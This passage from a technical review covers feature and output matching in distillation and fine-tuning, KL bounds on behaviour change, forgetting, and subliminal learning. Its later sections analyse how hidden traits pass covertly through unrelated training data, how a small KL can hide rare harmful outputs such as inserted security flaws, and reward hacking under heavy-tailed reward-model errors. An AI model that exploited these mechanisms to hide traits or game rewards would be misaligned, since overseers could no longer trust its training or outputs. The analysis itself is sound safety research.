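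When the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, none of these adjustments are needed, because the two models have the same layers, widths and coordinates, and the student's later layers already work with those coordinates. The squared distance between their hidden representations is exactly zero before fine-tuning, so any later distance comes from the training. Yang and colleagues point out that a teacher with the student's weights and a worked solution in its prompt also shares the student's coordinates, and they propose OPRD for that case. The distance then starts above zero because the solution changes the teacher's hidden representations.

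When the reference is an earlier copy of the model, squared distance penalizes every change to the matched vectors, including a rotation that later layers could compensate for and a new feature that the new task needs. CKA or a trainable projector would permit more of these changes, but would no longer hold the features to the coordinates that the two models share. For example, if fine-tuning rotated the features in the three-input example and left the readout alone, CKA would stay at 1 while the outputs changed from 1, 0 and 1 to 0, −1 and −1.

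## When matched representations act as a missing input

Feature matching can also transfer the effect of an input that only the teacher receives. The teacher computes a representation $z$ from that input, and the student's early layers learn to predict $z$ from the student's own input, $x$. The later layers then use this prediction. If it is accurate, the student behaves as though it had received $z$.

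The prediction is a function of $x$, so it can't give the later layers any information that $x$ lacks. The benefit must come from training. A network trained only on final outputs may never learn to compute a useful intermediate result, even when $x$ fully determines it. A loss on $z$ trains the early layers to compute that result.

### Squared loss and the conditional mean

For a given $x$, let $m(x)$ be the average of $z$ over all the cases that share this input, known as the conditional mean. If the student predicts a vector $a$, the expected squared distance splits into two parts:

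$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|z-a\|^2\mid x\big]=\|a-m(x)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\|z-m(x)\|^2\mid x\big]$$

The cross term vanishes because $z-m(x)$ averages to zero. The second part doesn't depend on $a$, so the best prediction is $m(x)$, and the student loses whatever part of $z$ its input doesn't predict.

Suppose $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and $x$ contains no information about it. The student learns to output 0, and the loss never falls below 1. If $x$ makes +1 80% likely, the student learns to output $0.8-0.2=0.6$, and the loss never falls below 0.64.

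A student trained on outputs with forward KL averages the teacher's probabilities over what it can't see, which gives a sensible distribution. Averaging representations, however, can give a vector that the teacher never produces. Suppose $z$ is either 1 or $-1$, and the teacher's later layers return $z^2$. The answer is 1 in both cases, so the missing information doesn't affect it. But a student that predicts the average, 0, and passes it through the same layers returns 0. Further training on outputs can correct this by changing the student's layers.

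### Reasoning without writing the steps

Language models often solve a problem more reliably if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, but the writing takes time. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, tried to move these steps into a model's hidden layers. Their teacher was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write the steps and then the answer. The student had to answer immediately. They trained it in three stages:

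1. The student receives the question and one vector from each layer of the teacher, recorded while the teacher processes the steps. These vectors replace the student's own hidden states just after the question, and the student learns to give the answer.
2. A second network, the emulator, receives only the question and learns to predict the teacher's vectors with squared loss.
3. The emulator's predictions replace the teacher's vectors, and the two networks train together on the answers.

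The vector from the lowest layer comes from the start of the steps, and the vectors from higher layers come from later positions. On four-digit multiplication, a small student model given these vectors reached 100% validation accuracy. When every vector came from the first position, where the teacher had not yet written any steps, accuracy was 30%, about the same as a model trained without steps. The student was therefore using the information about the steps in the vectors.

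The table shows percentage accuracy for GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and its speed on five-digit multiplication relative to answering immediately.

| | Four-digit multiplication | Five-digit multiplication | School word problems | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 76 | 2 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Predicted hidden states | 96 | 96 | 22 | 0.73 |
| Written steps | 100 | 100 | 44 | 0.14 |

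The training data for multiplication always set out the steps in the same way, so the question determines the steps, $m(x)$ equals $z$, and averaging loses nothing. The emulator adds a second network, but size alone doesn't explain the gain, since the 36-layer GPT-2 Large scored only 1% on five-digit problems without steps. Depth does seem to limit the method. With predicted hidden states, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small scored 97% on four-digit problems but only 10% on five-digit ones.

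A word problem can be solved in more than one way. To add Asumi's 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write "30 + 25" or "25 + 30". With squared loss, the emulator predicts the midpoint between the two hidden states, which corresponds to neither calculation. Deng and colleagues therefore had it predict several candidate vectors, each with a probability, and used the token the teacher wrote to decide which candidate to train. This raised the small model's validation accuracy from 11% to 20%.

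Even so, connecting the emulator to GPT-2 Medium without the third stage gave only 9% accuracy on word problems, worse than ordinary training without steps. The third stage, which trained both networks together on the answers, raised this to 22%. Training only the student and keeping the emulator fixed gave 13%. Before the third stage, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but afterwards they no longer could. So on word problems, the teacher's hidden states were mainly a good starting point, and the finished system didn't work by reproducing them.

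The method also needed a lot of data, about 808,000 examples for each multiplication task and 378,000 word problems.

### Predicting a clean image from a noisy one

Image generators provide a larger body of evidence. In training, a program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the direction $\epsilon-x_0$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and uses these predictions to remove the noise in small steps. (Most current systems do this with a compressed version of the image.)

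Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, added a feature-matching loss and called the method REPA. The teacher is a vision encoder such as DINOv2, a network trained separately to describe images. It receives the clean image and computes a vector $z_n$ for each patch $n$. The generator receives the noisy image, and one of its early layers computes a vector $h_n$ for the same patch. With a small network $g$ as the projector, the loss is

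$$L=L_{\text{denoise}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(z_n,\,g(h_n)\big)\Big]$$

The developer discards the encoder and the projector after training. Generation begins without a clean image, so the generator's early layers have to produce the features on their own.

A student trained with cosine similarity learns the direction of $m(x)$, the average of $z$ given $x$. If every $z$ has length 1, the average cosine between $z$ and a unit vector $u$ is $u\cdot m(x)$, which is largest when $u$ points along $m(x)$. When the noisy image is almost pure noise, the generator's input contains almost no information about the original image except its class label, such as "golden retriever", so the best prediction is the direction of the class average.

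*Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this by measuring how well a REPA generator's hidden states match the overall representation of each image. The match worsens as noise increases. At the highest noise level, the hidden states match no better than the class average does.

REPA nevertheless speeds up training considerably. The standard measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The generator SiT-XL/2 reached an FID of 8.3 after seven million training steps without REPA, and 7.9 after 400,000 steps with it. REPA also improved final quality when used with guidance, a technique that strengthens the effect of the class label during generation. It lowered FID from 2.06 to 1.80, and to 1.42 when Yu and colleagues applied guidance only at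 some noise levels.

They found that aligning the first few layers was enough, and suggest that this leaves the later layers free to add fine detail.

### A theorem about representation guidance

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diffusion Models with Flexible Representation Guidance*, derive a training objective for a generator that uses a representation $z$. They add noise to an image in steps, from the clean image $x_0$ to pure noise $x_T$, and assume that $z$ depends on the noisy versions only through $x_0$. This assumption holds when $z$ comes from an encoder that receives only the clean image.

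A model could then generate $z$ and the image together by removing noise down to step $t$, drawing $z$ from its distribution given $x_t$, and using $z$ in all the remaining steps. Any choice of $t$ can describe the same joint distribution. The theorem gives each choice a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights summing to one, and defines $A_t=\alpha_t+\dots+\alpha_T$. This is the share of the weight on versions in which $z$ is already available at step $t$. The two kinds of denoising step, with and without $z$, combine into a weighted geometric mean:

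$$\tilde p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,z)=\frac{1}{Z_t}\,p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,z)^{A_t}\,p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)^{1-A_t}$$

Here $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $q$ for the distribution of the real data and the added noise, an upper bound on the model's average negative log-likelihood is

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\ln\frac{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)}{\tilde p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,z)}-\sum_t\mathbb{E}\ln Z_t+\sum_t\alpha_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x_0)\,\|\,p(z\mid x_t)\big)$$

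up to a term for the starting noise that training can't change. The first sum trains the model to remove noise with the help of $z$. The last trains it to infer $z$ from the noisy image.

REPA follows from this only after several approximations. The derivation weights all steps equally and drops the middle sum, which is small in practice. It replaces the true $z$ with the model's own estimate of the mean of $z$, both in training and in generation. It also assumes that both distributions of $z$ are scattered around a mean direction with a fixed spread, which turns the KL into a cosine loss. Wang and colleagues report that training on the exact bound gave image quality similar to REPA's, so the approximations appear harmless in their setting.

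The evidence that a representation improves the images is experimental. The theorem doesn't establish it, because for a fixed model, including $z$ adds a KL divergence to the ordinary bound. A KL divergence is never negative, so the new bound is never tighter. The paper's method, REED, matches two encoders at different depths and trains on the representation loss alone before phasing in the denoising loss. After a million steps, it had an FID of 4.7, compared with 6.4 for REPA. Matching also helped a model that designs protein sequences. With features from the structure predictor AlphaFold 3, the model needed 70 passes through the data to recover 41.5% of the original sequence, instead of 250.

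### Supplying the representation openly

If a generator benefits from predicting $z$, it may benefit more from receiving $z$ as an input. Two papers from 2026 tested this, and they differ in where $z$ comes from during generation.

RECON (Razavi, Leng and Zheng, 2026, *Representation Conditioning for Generation*) keeps REPA's projector after training. During training, the model's later layers receive the average of the encoder's true vectors as an extra input only when the image is less than half noise. During generation, they receive the average of the projector's predictions instead. This closely follows the mechanism described at the start, since the later layers learn with the true $z$ and then use a prediction as if it were true.

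The researchers' explanation is that REPA leaves useful information in the projector, where the later layers can't easily reach it. Their own comparison suggests that access accounts for only a small part of the benefit. When the later layers received the projector's predictions during training as well, FID after 100,000 steps was 17.1, not far below REPA's 19.4. With the true vectors, it was 9.2. Most of the gain seems to come from giving the later layers an accurate representation during training.

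Training with the true vectors creates a mismatch with generation, when the later layers receive the projector's predictions, which are poor at high noise. When the later layers were trained with true vectors at every noise level, FID after 400,000 steps was 4.70 instead of 3.25. This mismatch doesn't explain why supplying predictions at every step of generation worked better than supplying them only at the noise levels used in training (FID 3.2 against 6.3). One possibility is that predictions close to the class average steer the generator toward typical images.

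During training, GC-REPA, from Ji and colleagues, gives the generator the average of the encoder's vectors for the clean image as an extra input. The generator still has to match all the individual vectors. For generation, a separate network with 96 million parameters samples a plausible average vector for the requested class, rather than predicting it from the noisy image.

Drawing a vector avoids the problem with conditional means. In the example with +1 and −1, the separate network would draw each value half the time and never 0. Ji and colleagues compared drawn vectors with average vectors using recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers. Their smallest generator had a recall of 0.62 with drawn vectors and 0.16 when every image in a class received the class's average vector.

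The table compares the methods on SiT-XL/2 after 400,000 steps without guidance.

| | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 17.2 | 0.63 |
| REPA | 7.9 | 0.65 |
| REED | 7.3 | 0.66 |
| RECON | 3.25 | 0.56 |
| GC-REPA | 3.0 | 0.61 |

RECON and GC-REPA improve FID far more than REED does, but both reduce variety. For GC-REPA, most of that loss comes from the network that samples the vectors. When the vectors came from real images instead, the smallest generator's recall rose to 0.67, above REPA's 0.65, and its FID was 10.2, still far below REPA's 24.4.

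Guidance removes much of the advantage. At 400,000 steps with guidance, GC-REPA scored 1.78 and REPA 1.98. RECON's best score, 1.49, is slightly worse than REPA's best of 1.42, although REPA trained for longer and the guidance techniques differed.

Ji and colleagues also claim that a model learns far more from conditioning and matching together than the sum of what it learns from each alone. Their measurements of hidden states support this, but their image quality results at 400,000 steps don't. At a high noise level, the hidden states' score for the overall representation rose by 0.58 with both methods, compared with 0.34 for the sum of the separate gains. On the smallest generator, REPA alone lowered FID from 33.0 to 24.4, the extra input alone lowered it to 16.5, and both together lowered it to 9.3. The joint gain of 23.7 points is close to the 25.1-point sum of the separate gains, so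 the effects on FID are roughly additive.

### Spatial structure drives the gain

Yu and colleagues had concluded that encoders with more meaningful features make better teachers. They judged features by how accurately a simple classifier could use them to identify the object in an image. In *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested 27 encoders and found only a weak correlation between this accuracy and FID (0.26 in absolute value).

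Spatial structure predicted FID much better. One measure of it takes the average cosine similarity between nearby patches and subtracts the average for distant patches. A high value means that the vectors distinguish one region of the image from another. Four such measures correlated with FID at 0.85 to 0.89. For example, features from the encoder PE-Core-G gave a classification accuracy of 83%, but using it as the teacher led to an FID of 32.3. A much smaller related encoder, tuned for spatial features, had an accuracy of 53% and led to a lower FID of about 21.

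Encoders differ in many ways, so a correlation across them could have other causes. For a more direct test, Singh and colleagues changed the features of a single encoder by adding a vector summarising the whole image to each patch's vector, which made the patch vectors more alike. Classification accuracy rose from 71% to 79%, while FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Even training with SIFT or HOG, older hand-designed descriptions of edges and local patterns, gave better results than training without an encoder.

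Ji and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by dividing the loss itself. Scale each patch's vectors to length 1, and let $\bar z$ and $\bar h$ be their averages over the image for the encoder and the generator. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n z_n\cdot h_n=\bar z\cdot\bar h+\frac{1}{N}\sum_n(z_n-\bar z)\cdot(h_n-\bar h)$$

The first term matches the image as a whole, and the second matches how its patches differ. Early in training, the first term alone improved FID by 9.7 points and the second alone by 20.1. When the generator also received the average vector as an input, the gains were 1.4 points for the first term and 19.9 for the second.

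The overall representation is thus more useful as an input than as a target to match. This may be because matching teaches the generator the representation's conditional mean. Heavy noise hides the overall scene, so the generator mostly learns the class average, whereas an input can specify a particular scene. At lower noise, the image shows enough of its layout for the generator to learn how patches relate.

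Applying this finding to REPA has improved it modestly. Singh and colleagues removed most of the global component from the encoder's vectors and replaced the projector with one that preserves spatial detail. These changes lowered FID at 400,000 training steps from 24.4 to 21.4 on the smallest generator and from 7.9 to 7.5 on SiT-XL/2.

### A coaching system where matching didn't help

*AIDE* (Ito, 2026) describes a system that writes feedback on a basketball player's technique. Its teacher receives the recorded body positions of a learner and an expert doing the same exercise. An encoder turns each recording into 16 vectors, and a frozen language model receives the learner's vectors and their differences from the expert's. The student receives only the learner's recording. It keeps the teacher's encoder unchanged and adds a trainable copy, whose output replaces the differences.

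The student trains on the coaches' written feedback alone. When Ito added the squared distance between the trainable copy's output and the teacher's differences to the loss, all six scores fell. Overlap with the coaches' text (ROUGE-L) fell from 22.3 to 21.6, and the score for naming the body parts that need work fell from 43.5 to 42.3. These are averages over three random seeds, and every drop is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the result is better evidence that matching didn't help than that it did harm. Ito also tested only one nonzero weight for the added loss.

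Ito attributes the differences to a comparison with an expert, which the student can't reproduce without the expert's recording. That can't be the whole explanation, because REPA helps even though a generator can't reproduce a clean image's features from heavy noise either.

The conditional mean gives a more specific reason. If $E$ is the encoder, $v$ the learner's recording and $w$ the expert's, the best prediction of the difference is

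$$\mathbb{E}\big[E(v)-E(w)\mid v\big]=E(v)-\mathbb{E}\big[E(w)\mid v\big]$$

The student already receives $E(v)$ from the frozen encoder, so the matching loss adds only the average encoding of the experts paired with that learner. The dataset pairs each learner with five experts and gives all five pairs the same written feedback. The loss therefore trains the student to predict an average expert, which may contain little information about this learner's mistakes. In REPA, by contrast, the predictable part of the target includes spatial structure that the generator would otherwise learn slowly.

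The student may still have benefited from the teacher's weights. Without the matching loss, it scored 22.3 on ROUGE-L, compared with 20.7 for a model that had never used expert recordings. Starting the trainable copy from the teacher's weights instead of random ones raised the body-part score from 36.0 to 43.5, though these scores varied widely between seeds.

### Importing structure and retaining it

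REPA and implicit chain of thought match representations to give the student something it lacks, and the loss that Ito added was meant to do the same. In these cases, the matching loss starts high because the student doesn't yet compute the teacher's representation, and it can't reach zero if the student's input doesn't fully determine that representation. The matching can also be temporary, since Wang and colleagues found that weakening or removing the REPA loss late in training gave equal or better images.

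A reference model used to preserve a student's existing abilities receives the same input as the student. That input fully determines the reference's representation, so there is no missing input to supply or average over. The matching term only resists change, and once a developer removes it, nothing in the remaining loss resists further drift. The image-quality gains in this section measure how well a generator learned a new task, so they are not evidence that feature matching protects an old one.

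## What closeness to a reference guarantees

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and measures a KL of 0.02 between it and its reference. This limits how much the model's behaviour can have changed, but the limit allows more change than one might expect from such a small number, and it applies only to the kind of input on which the developer compared the two models.

### From KL to behaviour

Take any set of replies $A$, such as all the replies that refuse a request, and write $S(A)$ and $R(A)$ for its probability under the student and the reference. The largest gap between these probabilities over all possible sets is the total variation distance, or TV. Pinsker's inequality connects it to the KL:

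$$|S(A)-R(A)|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(S,R)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

TV is symmetric, so the limit holds for either direction of KL, and the smaller KL gives the tighter limit. For a KL of 0.02 the limit is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so no behaviour's frequency can have changed by more than ten percentage points. In the earlier example of replies that open with "Sorry", Student B refused 38 percentage points more often than the reference, which is within the limit of 46 points given by its forward KL of 0.42.

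Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use this inequality to limit forgetting. Let $\eta(R)$ and $\eta(S)$ be the old and new models' average rewards on an earlier task, $B$ the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, and $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens. Then

$$|\eta(R)-\eta(S)|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $\bar D$ is the forward KL per token, averaged over the earlier task's questions and the old model's own answers to them. The proof has three steps:

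1. On a single question, the average rewards differ by at most $B$ times the TV, and so by at most $B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.
2. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the same limit holds with the KL averaged over questions.
3. The KL between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of the token-by-token KLs, which comes to $H\bar D$.

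The factor $H$ makes the bound weak for long answers. For 500-token answers, it guarantees that accuracy changes by at most ten points only if the KL per token averages 0.00004 or less. At 0.02 per token, the bound is over 200 points, which is uninformative because accuracy can't change by more than 100.

The larger problem is that GRPO and similar methods compute the KL penalty on questions from the new task, and the proof does not extend from those questions to the earlier task. The direction of the KL matters less, because a reverse KL on the student's answers would give the same kind of bound as long as the questions came from the earlier task.

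Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn, using GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the current task. The penalty raised the final average accuracy of the four-billion-parameter model from 48.5% to 52.2%, but lowered that of the two-billion-parameter model from 44.3% to 42.3%. It reduced forgetting on both models, although Luo and colleagues conclude that it didn't. In their table, accuracy fell between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole run by an average of 6.5 points with the penalty on both models, compared with 10.9 and 11.6 points without it. The penalty also reduced learning, by seven points on the smaller model, which therefore had less to forget. The bound doesn't explain this protection on other tasks, which must come from the weights that the tasks share.

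Ordinary fine-tuning on new data provides no such guarantee, even for a model that could keep its old behaviour at no cost. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, consider a model that shows an old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and a new one otherwise. In the simplest case, the two behaviours never produce the same output. If the training data show only the new behaviour, the forward KL from the data to the model is

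$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}+\text{(mismatch within the new behaviour)}$$

The first term is 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$ and reaches zero only at $\beta=0$. The best model by this measure never shows the old behaviour, even if it is still able to perform that behaviour well. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data shows the old behaviour, the best $\beta$ is $\lambda$.

The paper contrasts this with reverse KL, which avoids the collapse. The protection comes from the paper's reverse-KL target, which already contains the old behaviour, not from the direction of the KL. By the paper's own formulas, a forward KL to the same target would preserve the old behaviour too.

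### What a small average can hide

Pinsker's inequality is not very precise for rare behaviours. A sharper limit comes from splitting the KL as for CoKL, but into replies that show the behaviour and replies that don't, and dropping the terms for differences within each group. If the behaviour has probability $r$ under the reference and $s$ under the student, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,R)\;\ge\;s\ln\frac{s}{r}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-r}$$

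and the two sides are equal if nothing else changes. The table gives the smallest KL at which a behaviour with reference probability 0.1% can reach a new probability.

| New probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | infinite |
| 1.25% | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 2.4% | 0.054 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.367 | 0.100 |

So a reverse KL of 0.02 allows the rate of a behaviour to rise from 0.1% to about 1.25%. If the behaviour is inserting a security flaw into code, a service that answers a million coding requests a day could go from 1,000 flawed answers to about 12,500. A forward KL of 0.02 would allow 24,000. Even a reverse KL of 0.001 would allow a rare but useful behaviour to disappear entirely.

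Averaging over prompts hides even larger changes. If a student always gives a reply that the reference gives 0.1% of the time, the reverse KL on that prompt is $\ln 1000=6.9$. If this happens on one comparison prompt in 345 and nothing changes on the others, the average is only 0.02, even though the student's behaviour on one kind of request has reversed.

The bound on rewards also requires them to have a limited range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that without this limit, some policies can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL, but be no more useful than the reference. The result applies if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, while the true quality of replies has no such tail.

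For example, suppose errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so an error above a million has a probability of one in a trillion. A student that gives replies with errors that large 0.05% of the time has a reverse KL of only about 0.01, but its average reward rises by at least 500. This happens because the KL grows with the logarithm of a reply's rarity, while the reward grows with the error.

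Kwa and colleagues also show that with light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty can raise true quality, and the reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. The heavy-tailed result shows only that bad policies exist near the reference, not that training finds them, and it doesn't apply to rewards between 0 and 1. But it does extend the rare-behaviour example by showing that a small KL, which limits how often harmful replies occur, doesn't limit the average damage if a single reply can do unlimited damage.

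### Small changes to the weights

So far, each prompt has had its own distribution of replies. In a real network, one weight update changes the replies to many prompts. For small updates, we can compare output matching and feature matching by expanding both losses in the weight change $\Delta$.

On an input $x$, the logits change by about $J_z\Delta$. The Jacobian $J_z$ contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight. The KL is smallest at $\Delta=0$, where both its value and its slope are zero, so the leading term is quadratic. With $p$ as the vector of the reference's probabilities,

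$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,\qquad F=J_z^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J_z$$

$F$ is called the Fisher information matrix. Both directions of KL have the same leading term, so the choice between them matters only for larger changes. The representations change by about $J_h\Delta$, so for feature matching the squared distance is

$$\|h_S-h_R\|^2\approx\Delta^\top J_h^\top J_h\,\Delta$$

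Both losses average these expressions over the comparison inputs.

For weights before the matched layer, the chain rule gives $J_z=J_{\text{out}}J_h$, where $J_{\text{out}}$ measures how the logits respond to the representation. Output matching therefore counts each change in the representation according to its effect on the probabilities, while feature matching counts all directions equally. Saadi and Wang rank coordinates using the same kind of derivative. For weights after the matched layer, $J_h$ is zero, so matching a middle layer does not constrain the later layers.

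Suppose a model answers yes or no, and the logit for "yes" relative to "no" is $h_1+0.1h_2$. The table shows the value of each loss when one coordinate changes by 0.2.

| | Squared distance | KL, "yes" at 50% | KL, "yes" at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ changes by 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| $h_2$ changes by 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.00005 | 0.000002 |

The KL is 25 times smaller when the model is confident, because the same change in the logit barely changes the probability. Feature matching penalizes the change equally in both cases. This might protect a confident answer from many small changes in the same direction, but it also penalizes changes that would never affect an answer.

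Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps only the diagonal of $F$ and penalises $\tfrac12\sum_k F_{kk}\Delta_k^2$. A developer can discard the old inputs after using them to estimate the diagonal. But the diagonal ignores how changes to different weights combine. For $F=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, the full penalty $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ is 0 for the change $(1,-1)$ and 2 for $(1,1)$, while the diagonal penalty is 1 for both.

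Luo and colleagues avoid estimating $F$ by assuming that the weights that moved most while the model learned earlier tasks have the largest $F_{kk}$. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), penalises further movement of those weights. After the five tasks, the four-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for the best reinforcement learning method without this penalty. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave only 56.2%.

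The Fisher argument only partly explains this result. It leads to a penalty on squared movement, but accuracy with that penalty was 57.4%. The large gain appeared only with a penalty on the absolute size of the movement, which keeps most protected weights almost fixed instead of letting all of them move a little.

### Changes that the comparison inputs miss

Output matching and feature matching depend on $\Delta$ only through its effects at the comparison inputs. Neither penalizes a weight change that has no effect at those inputs, whatever its effects at other inputs.

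A simple example is a model with two weights and output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The reference has weights $(1,1)$, and every comparison input is a multiple of $(1,0)$. A student with weights $(1,-1)$ gives the same outputs as the reference on all of these inputs, so the penalty is zero. But on $(0,1)$, the reference outputs $1$ and the student outputs $-1$. Strengthening the penalty doesn't help, because it has no gradient with respect to $w_2$. Matching the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ as features doesn't help either, because the second is zero on every comparison input.

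The penalty can even make the damage worse. Suppose the new task requires an output of 0 on $(1,1)$, where the reference gives 2. Without a penalty, gradient descent lowers both weights equally and ends at $(0,0)$, so the output on $(0,1)$ falls from 1 to 0. With the penalty, $w_1$ has to return to 1, so training ends at $(1,-1)$ and the output on $(0,1)$ falls to −1.

Large models have very many such directions. Matching one layer of width 4,096 at 1,000 text positions restricts at most 4.1 million directions of weight change, while Qwen3-8B has about eight billion weights. Using new comparison text in every batch restricts more directions, but only those that affect the model on that kind of text.

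### Subliminal learning

The linear example suggests that matching on unrelated inputs offers no protection, but subliminal learning, which the first section illustrated with the owl-preferring model, seems to show the opposite. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who discovered it, also proved a theorem in which a teacher and a student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss $L$, and the student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on any inputs. To first order, the student's step can't increase $L$, even if the inputs have nothing to do with $L$.

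The proof is short for a squared loss. Let $v$ be the teacher's weight change and $J$ the Jacobian of the outputs on the student's training input. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jv$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top Jv$. Its dot product with the teacher's change is

$$v\cdot\eta J^\top Jv=\eta\,\|Jv\|^2\ge 0$$

Since $v$ points in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest, any step with a positive component along $v$ also reduces $L$.

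The linear example is consistent with this theorem. If the student has weights $(1,-1)$ and the teacher $(1,1)$, then $v=(0,2)$. On the comparison input $(1,0)$, $Jv=0$, so the student doesn't move and the theorem holds with equality. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a version for networks with several sets of outputs in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They also point out that transfer requires the two kinds of input to share some gradient directions.

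A small overlap may bring little improvement. If the comparison input is $(1,0.1)$ and the student trains until it matches the teacher there, its weights become $(1.20,-0.98)$. Its output on $(0,1)$ moves only from −1 to −0.98, while the teacher's is 1. Its output on $(1,0)$, which was correct before, rises from 1 to 1.20. The student is now closer to the teacher in weight space, but it gives a worse answer on $(1,0)$, which the theorem doesn't cover.

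Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small network for classifying handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified over half of the real digits correctly.

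Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with 100 random seeds and got an average accuracy of 55.3%. The theorem covers one step, so they checked whether the student's updates kept pointing in a direction that helps with digits. The updates did so on 78% of steps, but very weakly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the helpful component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance level, although the student still matched the three outputs just as well.

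They also added a KL penalty toward the student's starting point and reduced it to zero by the end of training. Accuracy was still 49.0%, because the student learned faster as the penalty weakened. This shows that a temporary penalty mostly delays the transfer, though a permanent one might limit it more.

In Li and colleagues' version of the experiment, accuracy was 75.2% when teacher and student had the same initial weights and 9.5% when they didn't. Noise images also worked better than real digits, and Li and colleagues think this is because noise activates more of the network's directions. To extend their argument to many steps, they assume the other effects on the weights average out. Kitkana and Arora's measurements are consistent with this assumption but don't prove it.

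Li and colleagues gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden instruction to love cats and had it generate number sequences. A student trained on the numbers named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, up from 3.1%. In another experiment, the student matched the teacher's hidden state on only two to five randomly chosen coordinates out of 3,584. It named the cat in 50% to 63% of answers, so feature matching can also transmit a trait.

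The type of prompt used to generate the training text also mattered. Students named the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical text. The paper attributes this order to how many directions each type of input activates. But gibberish is less constrained than numbers, so this explanation seems to predict that gibberish would work best.

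The theorem doesn't directly cover this experiment, because the teacher differs from the student by a prompt, not by a weight change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar one. Training only the digit network's bias terms, which amounts to adding such vectors, left accuracy near 10%. Subliminal learning may therefore have different causes in the two settings.

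### How far subliminal learning depends on the setup

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that Cloud and colleagues' condition that the teacher and student share a base model also held for a learned skill, counting letters. Training on a skilled teacher's outputs raised the score of a student with the same base model from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A student with a different base model did not improve, scoring 9.5%, although direct training could raise its score to 80.9%.

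*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports weaker transfer between different models, using families of small models that differ in their initial weights or pretraining data. The table shows how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

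| Teacher and student | Pythia, share of runs | Pythia, rise | OLMo, share of runs | OLMo, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "different data" means the same texts in a different order. Sharing initial weights helps transfer in Pythia but not in OLMo, and transfer can occur without it in both families. In both, transfer is strongest when teacher and student start as the same trained model, as a reference model and its fine-tuned copy do.

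Tang and colleagues also tested reverse KL on the student's own text, the loss that developers use to keep a fine-tuned model close to a reference. The preference passed to the student even though they screened that text for references to the animal. When they kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens in a forward-KL loss and excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear.

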